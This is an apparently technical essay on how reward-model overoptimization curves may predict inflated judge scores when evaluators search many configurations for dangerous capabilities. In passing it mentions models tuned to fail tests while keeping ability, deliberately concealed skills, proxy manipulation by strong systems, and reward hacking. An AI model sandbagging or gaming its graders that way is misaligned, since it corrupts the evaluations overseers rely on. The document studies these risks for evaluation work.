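# Reward-model overoptimization curves as a model of score inflation when evaluators search against a judge

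## What evaluators search for, and what a proxy reward is

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train language models on predicted human approval. People cannot rate every output a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. When overoptimization occurs, the predicted ratings keep rising, while real quality rises at first and then falls. Evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, do something similar. They try many ways of running a system, use an automated grader to score the results, and keep the best score. It is an open question whether experiments on reward models can predict how inflated that best score is.

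Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can write a workable plan for a dangerous laboratory procedure. The model refuses a plain request, so she tries thirty configurations and draws ten answers from each. Each configuration is one choice of prompt, tools, sampling settings and scaffold (the code around a model that lets it act in several steps). Another language model uses a written rubric to score all 300 answers from 0 to 10. Most get a 1 or a 2. The highest score is 9, which she reports in her write-up.

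The case is invented, but the practice is common. Her search budget, the number of configurations or samples she tries before reporting, is fairly small. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated graders in tests of models' safety training, covers a sampling method that makes up to 10,000 trials per query.

### Why evaluators search

A single attempt understates what a model can do. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, gives three reasons in its example guidelines for evaluators to care about the higher figure. Somebody may steal or modify the model and improve it. Users of a widely deployed model will try many approaches, and some will find one that works. And a developer could have tuned the model to fail the specific test even though it keeps most of the ability. METR therefore tells evaluators with several versions of a model or scaffold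 to use the best performer, either by running them all or by justifying a shortlist.

This work is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists "generating multiple candidate responses and then choosing the best one" among its standard techniques, along with better prompts, tools and scaffolds. It cites research that likens the gains from elicitation to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *The Elicitation Game*, which tests elicitation methods on models with deliberately concealed skills, notes that people have sometimes elicited new abilities from models long after release.

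Search is now nearly an obligation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimize under-elicitation. The same page lists pass@5 results from developers' tests, which count a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's commitment to connect its model to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance".

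Nearly all of this guidance is about the risk of underestimating what models can do. METR also warns of lucky guesses, scaffolds that fit only the practice tasks, and bugs that give wrong solutions a high score. It calls its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation using them. In its post, the AI Security Institute repeatedly warns about underestimation but does not warn about graders that score too high.

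### The judge, and the score that it stands in for

Some tasks can be scored without a grader's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or an agent retrieves a secret string from a server. A written plan for a dangerous laboratory procedure has no such check, because nobody will carry out the procedure to see if it works. Experts could read all the answers, but this quickly becomes expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels, 4,272 of them through a commercial labelling service, but still labelled only answers that an automated grader had already marked as harmful. Most of the rest were plain failures, and labelling them would have used up the budget.

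When no mechanical check exists, evaluators score outputs with a judge, an automated grader that is usually a language model or a smaller classifier. The judge's score is the proxy score, an imperfect measure that the search maximizes. The gold score is the one the evaluator treats as the truth, and ideally it comes from careful human checking. A false positive is an output that the judge counts as a success but a careful human does not. The judge's precision is the share of its positives that are real successes.

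The evaluator also chooses what the gold score measures. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether a model complied with a harmful request, and an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. Our evaluator wants to know whether the plan would work, so she needs a stricter gold score, and more of the answers her judge flags would count as false positives.

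Some searches explicitly optimise the judge's score from the start. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train an "investigator" model to write prompts for a target model. For behaviours that only a written rubric can describe, a verifier model assigns a probability that the target's response meets the rubric, and they train the investigator to maximise that probability.

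### Reward models, and two ways to optimize against them

A reward model is a kind of automated grader. People look at pairs of responses and say which they prefer, and the developer trains a model on those preferences to score any single response, with higher scores for the kind of response people chose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the main experiments on overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for them as well, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard in place of people, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. They could then get the gold score of any output at almost no cost. They acknowledge that this setup leaves out the mismatch between what human labellers mark and what people actually want.

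They optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model produces n candidates and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model unchanged. Our evaluator does the same when she keeps the top answer of ten from one configuration. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

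To put an amount on the optimization, Gao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized system and the starting model. Take an output of the optimized system and ask how many times more probable it is there than under the starting model. The average of the natural logarithm of that ratio, over the optimized system's outputs, is the KL divergence, in units called nats. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement:

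KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 10 samples gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the original policy. With 300 samples it is 4.7 nats, with 1,000 it is 5.9, and with 60,000 it is 10.0, so the divergence grows very slowly with the number of samples. Reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence for a similar gain in score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two methods.

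Overoptimization, in these terms, means optimizing a proxy past the point where the gold score stops improving. That point is the gold peak.

### What the search adds to the judge's ordinary error

A judge makes mistakes with no search at all. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the bias out. Let θ be the true success rate, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of real successes that it accepts) and q₀ its specificity (the share of failures that it rejects). The success rate according to the judge is then, on average,

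q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Their running example is a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. If the model's true success rate is 5%, the judged rate will be 33%. The judged rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 75%, and too low when it is above that. So when a dangerous ability is rare, the ordinary bias of such a judge is upward.

*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence method for audio-language models, includes a check in which blinded annotators and a judge labelled the same 500 responses as safe or unsafe. The judge called 226 of them unsafe, and the annotators agreed on 183, a precision of 81%. The judge missed 3 responses that the annotators labelled unsafe. In all 43 false positives, the model refused, then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate, and the judge flagged the response for its topic.

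This error also depends on which model's answers the judge is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well the same judge separated right from wrong answers by two models. The measure was sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where zero is no better than chance and one is perfect. On a set of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. An evaluator therefore has to measure ordinary bias on the model she is testing rather than reuse the figure from an earlier model.

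Search inflation is what comes on top:

search inflation = (proxy − gold, for the result found by search) − (proxy − gold, for a single unselected attempt)

Suppose a model can never do a certain task, and the judge wrongly passes 1% of its attempts. With one attempt, the gap between the proxy and gold scores is one percentage point. If the evaluator instead makes 300 attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them passes, the chance of at least one false pass is about 95%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. The gap grows from 1 point to about 95, so the search inflation is about 94 points, although the judge and the model are the same.

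Search inflation can be large even when the search finds real ability. If better prompting raises the true success rate from 5% to 15% and the judged rate from 10% to 50%, the true gain is 10 points, but the gap between the judged and true rates grows by 30 points, from 5 to 35.

The standard correction for ordinary bias does not account for the effect of search. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates on a human-labeled sample and solve the formula for θ. If that sample consists of unselected answers, its error rates do not apply to answers selected by a search. The search selected those answers because the judge passed them, so every failure among them is one of the judge's mistakes.

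### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from the goal

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, which respond differently to more search. Regressional and extremal effects require only that someone keep whatever scores high on the proxy.

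In the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. For example, a judge may give one answer a 9 and another a 5 when both deserve a 6, and the evaluator will select the 9. Statisticians call this upward bias in the selected winner's score the winner's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant say it affects every inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, because someone who knows the size of the noise can discount the score accordingly.

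Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those where the proxy tracked the goal. Prompts built to get around safety training can produce distorted text that looks nothing like the responses developers used to validate the judge. The judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the distorted text. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

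Causal Goodhart requires someone to change a feature that correlates with success but doesn't cause it. For example, an evaluator might notice that successful answers rarely apologize and rewrite her prompts to rule out apologies, which raises the score without changing the plans. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

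In the adversarial kind, another agent with different goals acts on the proxy. The nearest example in testing is a model that answers a dangerous request with text that sounds harmful but is useless. Classifiers mistake this text for a genuinely harmful answer, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cites the behaviour from earlier work. It is debatable whether such a model has its own goals in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, but the judge's score is wrong either way.

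### Three answers

The published work supports three views of how well the curves from reward-model experiments predict score inflation from an evaluator's search. These views are interpretations of that literature, and no organized groups advocate them.

One answer is that the same curve applies, because a judge is a learned proxy like a reward model and keeping the top-scoring answer is best-of-n. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score should then widen predictably with the search budget until the gold score starts to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to extremal effects. If this reading is right, an evaluator who searches long enough will report a worse answer than one she passed over earlier.

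The inflation could also come only from selection on noise. In that case, a longer search inflates the winner's score more, but the winner is still, on average, at least as good as the answers it beat. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal and strong when it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. If noise is the only cause, evaluators face the weak form at worst, and discounting the reported score would fix most of the problem.

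The remaining answer is that evaluator search is a different problem. Our evaluator drew her 300 answers from thirty configurations, so there is no single starting distribution from which to measure a KL divergence. Many evaluators also search adaptively, using earlier judge scores to choose what to try next, and this can lead them to a weakness specific to one judge. On this view, the evaluator can't use any number from a curve fitted to reward models, and has to measure the inflation on her own judge, with her own search.

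## What the reward-model experiments measured

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured overoptimization against human judgments two years before Gao and colleagues fitted curves to it. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, optimized language models against it to different degrees, and asked people to judge the results. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

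*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a similar result with human raters. In a run of plain PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in this work), the proxy score rose throughout, but the raters saw an improvement after 79 training steps and a severe decline by step 158.

Comparing two checkpoints shows the direction of change but not the shape of the curve. Plotting a curve requires estimating, at every point, how often people prefer one system to another, and each estimate takes many ratings when the difference is small.

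### A large reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a 6-billion-parameter gold model. OpenAI had trained it for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, and the experiments used the same kind of prompts, a broad range of written instructions. The policy, which is the language model being optimized, had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in one comparison.

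The gold model scored pairs of the policy's answers to the same prompt, and the experimenters marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 of these synthetic comparisons, held out 10% for validation and trained the proxies on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The experimenters left out two smaller ones that did barely better than chance.

The response with the higher gold score always won the comparison, so the labels lack the noise of human labeling, where labelers disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. The only errors left in the proxies come from having too few parameters or too few examples to copy the gold model exactly.

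Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so the experimenters shifted them so that the unoptimized policy's average score was zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 1 therefore means an answer one standard deviation better than the unoptimized policy's average answer.

### Where the KL formula comes from

The best-of-n formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, comes from an appendix by Stiennon and colleagues, who had run best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples. The derivation ranks all the answers the policy could give to a prompt by proxy score and gives each a position u between 0 and 1, so that an answer at 0.9 beats 90% of what the policy produces. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, so its density is 1 everywhere. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its position is n·uⁿ⁻¹.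 This is also the ratio of the two densities, and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over winners. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

This calculation uses only the order of the answers. Best-of-100 has the same KL divergence whether the judge is excellent or terrible, so the divergence measures how strongly the answers were selected, not what they were selected for.

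The derivation also assumes that answers never tie and almost never repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound on the KL divergence, and that it is close to the true value when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one. In their counterexample, a policy has only two possible answers, which are equally likely. Even if the better answer always wins, the KL divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

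Long free-text answers rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is probably close for most of the reward-model experiments. It is less accurate when the judge only passes or fails answers. Suppose the judge passes 1% of answers and the evaluator picks at random among the passes. Once her search reliably finds a pass, further samples change nothing, and the KL divergence can never exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats. The formula reaches that figure at about 270 samples and keeps rising, so past that point it overstates how much optimization has occurred.

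### Two curves and their peaks

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d = √KL. For best-of-n, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how quickly the gold score rises with distance, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. The experimenters fitted the two coefficients separately for each method and found that they change with the size of the proxy and the amount of its training data. The experimenters attributed the shortfall in α mostly to regressional Goodhart and β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

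The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d. Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/(2β), where KL = α²/(4β²) and R = α²/(4β)

Under the paper's formula, the gold score peaks at distance d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score. Past the peak, the gold score declines and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. At that point, the selected answer is no better on average than a single random draw.

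For a sense of scale, take α = 1 and β = 0.25. These values are invented and belong to no real reward model.

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. The gain peaks at about 147 samples and then declines slowly, because d grows slowly with n. Losing a third of the gain takes about 400 times as many samples as reaching the peak. On average, drawing 10,000 samples produces a slightly worse answer than drawing ten, but with a higher proxy score.

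The peak's location is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.125 instead, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 4 nats to 16, or from 147 samples to about 24 million. An evaluator who knew her judge's β only to within a factor of two could not tell whether a search of a few hundred samples had passed the peak or was still far short of it.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives

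d = e^(α/β − 1), with R = β·e^(α/β − 1)

The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times the distance of its peak. Coefficients from one method cannot be used in the other's formula. For example, α = 1 and β = 0.25 would put the reinforcement learning peak at a distance of 20, or about 400 nats. Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning form cannot be right very close to zero distance, because its slope there is infinite. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the problem, but the new curve extrapolated substantially worse.

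### How well the curves predicted

The experimenters found both formulas by trial and error, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, since a flexible enough search will find a formula to fit anything. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula passed a weaker test, in which they fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the extrapolation with the rest.

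The best-of-n test extends from 1,000 to 60,000 samples, but this raises the distance d only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%. The test still covers nearly any number of samples an evaluator could practically draw, so its range is not a limitation if the search really is best-of-n from one fixed distribution.

Gao and colleagues then varied the proxy's size and found that larger proxies led to less overoptimization. With the policy and the amount of data held constant, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy size and only β had to change. They could therefore predict the peak gold score for a proxy from its size.

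More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times had no effect on it.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also conjectures that two proxy reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that error through model size or through training data. The paper describes its evidence for this as weak. If true, the result would be very useful to evaluators, because checking a judge on a fixed set of labeled answers takes far less work than checking it under a long search.

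Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiments compared only two sizes, from the same family and trained on the same demonstrations, so they don't establish that an evaluator could measure inflation on one model and apply the figure to a stronger one. Fiedler found that one judge's accuracy changed a great deal between models from different developers, which is a reason not to expect the same constancy in general.

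### Comparing methods, and refreshing the proxy

Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL divergence, partly because it grows differently in each. Under best-of-n, it grows with the logarithm of n. Under reinforcement learning, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. More generally, they point out that a policy can drift in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and add very little KL divergence.

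The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score. An evaluator comparing different kinds of search would therefore do better to match them by how much they raise the judge's score than by KL divergence.

A standard precaution in reinforcement learning is to lower the reward as the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy grows. In these experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from the initial policy but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The experimenters warn that this result may depend on their settings.

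They also used the reinforcement learning formula to work out what happens if developers periodically collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy. Split a total distance d into k rounds, each covering d/k with a new proxy, and assume that α and β stay the same in each round and that distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

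The final gold score is higher by βd·log k than with a single proxy. Retraining reduces the loss that β describes but not the shortfall in α, so the proxy still overstates the gain in gold score in every round. Gao and colleagues calculated this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it experimentally.

### The missing half of the gap

Search inflation is the difference between the proxy and gold scores, and the formulas above describe only the gold score. Gao and colleagues also tried to fit the proxy score but found no satisfactory fit. The proxy score looks linear in d, but for best-of-n it curves just enough that a linear fit did not work well. The other fits they tried underestimated the proxy score when extrapolated to larger KL divergences.

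The error in the published proxy fits matters more to an evaluator than to a developer. A developer who wants to know when to stop training needs the peak of the gold curve, which the formula gives. An evaluator who has a judge's score of 9 and wants to know how much to subtract needs both the gold and proxy curves. If she used the published proxy fits to predict the gap between the curves after a long search, their known error would make her prediction too small.

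The curves are also averages over many prompts, and single prompts do not follow them closely. The paper tabulates the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy. With one sample, the winning answer is a ramble about mussels. With ten, it is the correct answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. With 30, a vaguer answer wins, the proxy score rises from 0.23 to 0.65, and the gold score falls below zero. From 100 to 1,000 samples, the winner is a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Up to this point the scores follow the usual overoptimization pattern, but the gold score recovers to 0.27 at 3,000 samples and reaches 0.55, the highest in the table, at 30,000 samples for an answer about potholes.

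The gold score of that single riddle rose, fell and rose again. The gold model, whose scores count as the truth in this experiment, also scored the pothole higher than the sponge. An evaluator who reports the best answer to one dangerous question is likewise dealing with a single case, so she could learn little about that answer even from a perfectly known average curve.

### What the setup leaves out

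Gao and colleagues acknowledge that every experiment in the paper uses the InstructGPT prompts, although they mention seeing visually similar results in WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web. They also note that they studied only two optimization methods and mostly kept PPO's default settings.

The paper also raises the concern that the gold model and the proxies may share mistakes, because they have the same architecture and developer. The experiment can't detect a proxy error that the gold model also makes, since both scores go up together, but human checkers would see it. If such errors are common, the true gap is wider than the measured one, though these data can't be used to estimate by how much.

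They also did not expect to capture adversarial Goodhart, because their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They think stronger systems may become capable of it and that the curves could then no longer hold, so they "advise caution when using these results for extrapolation." This is a serious limitation for evaluators, who test the strongest systems available, often because they suspect those systems can behave strategically.

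### Label noise and the size of the search

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiments with openly available Pythia models and a different gold reward model. It found similar trends for best-of-n and PPO, which is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one company's models.

They had difficulty seeing overoptimization in best-of-n at the values of n they could feasibly run, so they added 25% label noise to the comparisons that trained the proxies. They took the idea from *AlpacaFarm*, in which Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on preferences with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels flipped and ran best-of-n against each. Of these noise levels, 25% was the smallest that produced overoptimization, and the added noise accounted for most of the effect.

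Gao and colleagues found that the gold score fell even with clean labels, so noise is not strictly necessary for a fall. But their proxies were as small as 3 million parameters and their searches as long as 60,000 samples. With a reasonably good proxy and a modest search, the gold score may still be rising when the search ends. Whether an evaluator sees a fall depends on how noisy her judge is, and the *AlpacaFarm* ratios suggest that it takes about one reversed preference in four to produce one.

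### The same shape without a separate reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the trained and starting models acts as an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such methods also overoptimize.

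"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports experiments on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. The experiments used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven different limits on how far the model could move from its starting point. The gold score was the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model increased. In runs with loose limits, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

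Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which formula describes it better. The choice matters for extrapolation because the formulas decline at different rates past the peak.

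The mechanism behind the hump may also be different. With a separate reward model, the usual explanation is that the policy starts producing outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the direct methods go wrong because preference data leave too much undetermined. In their smallest example, a model can give three answers, and the data contain one comparison preferring the first to the second and one preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is then equally low for a model that splits its probability between those two answers and for one that always gives the third, which doesn't appear in the data. Since different failures can produce similar curves, an evaluator who found a hump in her results could not infer the cause from its shape.

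Larger models overoptimized less here. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly did so at all. In these methods the language model is its own reward model, so a larger model is also a larger proxy, and larger proxies overoptimized less in the earlier experiments too. The result therefore need not conflict with the earlier finding that policy size makes little difference.

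For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs of answers and how good the trained model was. IPO showed a weak correlation that came entirely from differences in model size. Together with the weak evidence from 2022, these results leave evaluators with no good reason to expect a judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons to predict how well it will stand up to optimization.

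The experiment uses GPT-4 win rates as its gold standard. These come from an automated judge, the kind of grader that serves as the proxy in an evaluator's search. The experiment therefore measures how well a trained model's quality holds up when such a judge rates it, and cannot reveal the judge's own errors.

### How much the gold score can gain

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes their curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer trains the proxy on M comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain in gold score grows in proportion to

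√min(log M, K)

The argument uses a simplified model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two separate limits apply to the gain in average gold score, and one comes from K, the KL divergence in nats. Raising the average of a normal distribution by x standard deviations requires at least x²/2 nats, so K nats can raise the average gold score by at most σ√(2K). This limit would hold even for somebody who could see the gold scores. It explains why the gold score in the earlier experiments rose in proportion to √KL at first.

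The limit from M concerns information. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others. Of those answers, only some fraction p will be relevant to a new prompt. The best that anyone can do with the labels is to pick the best of about 2pM draws, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Combining the limits gives

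gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of this bound. They advise developers to scale K with log(pM), because slower growth forgoes available gains and faster growth risks overoptimization. But p, which measures how well preferences about one prompt carry over to another, is a stylized quantity, so the theory gives a growth rate for K, not a specific value.

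The theory also does not predict a fall in gold score. The proxy in the proof assigns each answer its expected gold score given the labels. With this ideal proxy, the average proxy score of the answers the policy selects equals their average gold score, so scores are not inflated however strong the optimization. Once the information in the labels is used up, further optimization has no benefit but does no harm. Real reward models are not ideal in this sense, so the law is best read as describing the height of the peak.

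The experiments used much larger and newer models than the 2022 work. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and arranged the answers into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. For testing, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for n up to 8,192 (8.0 nats), and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

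With noiseless labels and the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, √log M fit these peak scores with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. For the larger proxies, the R² for √log M was 0.989 and 0.972. These figures barely changed when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers by their proxy scores to imitate an idealized form of reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963.

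Plain log M fits nearly as well as √log M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, log M has an R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M, and with noisy labels it fits slightly better. The researchers' tests cannot distinguish the two formulas for that proxy in any setting, or for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels under tilting. They do distinguish them for both larger proxies when the labels are noiseless. Each fit uses ten trained models and two free parameters, and over the experiment's range of M, log M and √log M are nearly linear functions of each other. The experiment rules out fast growth with more data and moderately supports the square root in particular.

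Under either formula, more data improves the proxy slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √log M by only 1.4. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with policies that developers actually train, to future work.

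## The view that evaluator search follows the same curve

On this view, an evaluator who makes many attempts at a task and reports the one her judge scores highest is doing what Gao and colleagues did in their best-of-n experiments. Their curves apply to her search too, once she has matched each part of the experiment to a part of her search.

| Reward-model experiments | Evaluator's search |
|---|---|
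| Response to a prompt | Transcript of one attempt at a task |
| Starting policy | Default distribution of configurations |
| Reward model | Judge |
| Gold reward model | Careful human checking |
| Number of samples, n | Search budget |

The best-of-n formulas apply to any output a grader can score, including a transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, which may be much longer than a response. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, puts training, sampling and prompt revision into one mathematical framework, in which the output can be a whole trajectory. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) applies best-of-n to transcripts. Its judges were worse at picking a research agent's one verified run from a set that also held four to seven flawed runs than at picking it over a single flawed run. Some of that drop comes from the larger number of rivals, since a judge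 that gets 80% of pairwise comparisons right, with independent errors, will rank the right run above five rivals only 33% of the time.

An evaluator with thirty configurations can still have a single starting distribution if she treats the choice of configuration as part of the draw. If she picks one of the thirty at random for every attempt, all her attempts come from a mixture of the thirty, and she can measure KL divergence from that mixture.

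A prompted judge can stand in for a reward model, but it may be a poor substitute because it grades more crudely. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The answers came from two models and two system prompts, much like an evaluator's mix of configurations. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Choosing the answer it scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick.

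Human checking is the most natural replacement for the gold model, though it costs more and adds noise. Because Gao and colleagues set both scores to zero for the unoptimized policy, the gap they plot between them is search inflation. Wahi defines the same quantity and notes that it depends on the scores' units, so the evaluator's judge and experts have to use the same scale.

### What is exact and what is not

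Beirami and colleagues derive the winner's distribution for any starting distribution with finitely many outputs, assuming that no two have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that one attempt scores no higher than transcript y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

probability that y wins = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

For y to win, none of the n attempts can score higher than y, and at least one must score the same. The formula doesn't depend on how the outputs were produced, so making n independent attempts and keeping the one the judge scores highest is exactly best-of-n.

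The evaluator in the running example took exactly ten answers from each of thirty configurations, which is slightly different from 300 independent draws. Her method cannot miss a good configuration by chance, so its top judge score is on average at least as high. The formula would hold exactly if she drew a new configuration at random for each attempt.

The gold score of the winner also has an exact expression. Let Q(u) be the average gold score of answers at position u in the judge's ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average gold score after best-of-n as

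V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

This is an average of Q that puts more weight on the top of the ranking as the budget grows. At n = 64, about half the weight is on the top 1% of answers. Gui and colleagues also prove that V cannot change direction more times than Q does. A larger budget can therefore make the selected answer worse only if, somewhere in the ranking, answers that the judge scores higher are worse on average.

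This mathematics doesn't imply that the gold score must follow Gao's parabola. Wahi gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so more search never lowers the true score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy must eventually lower the true score, but a given judge may or may not meet them.

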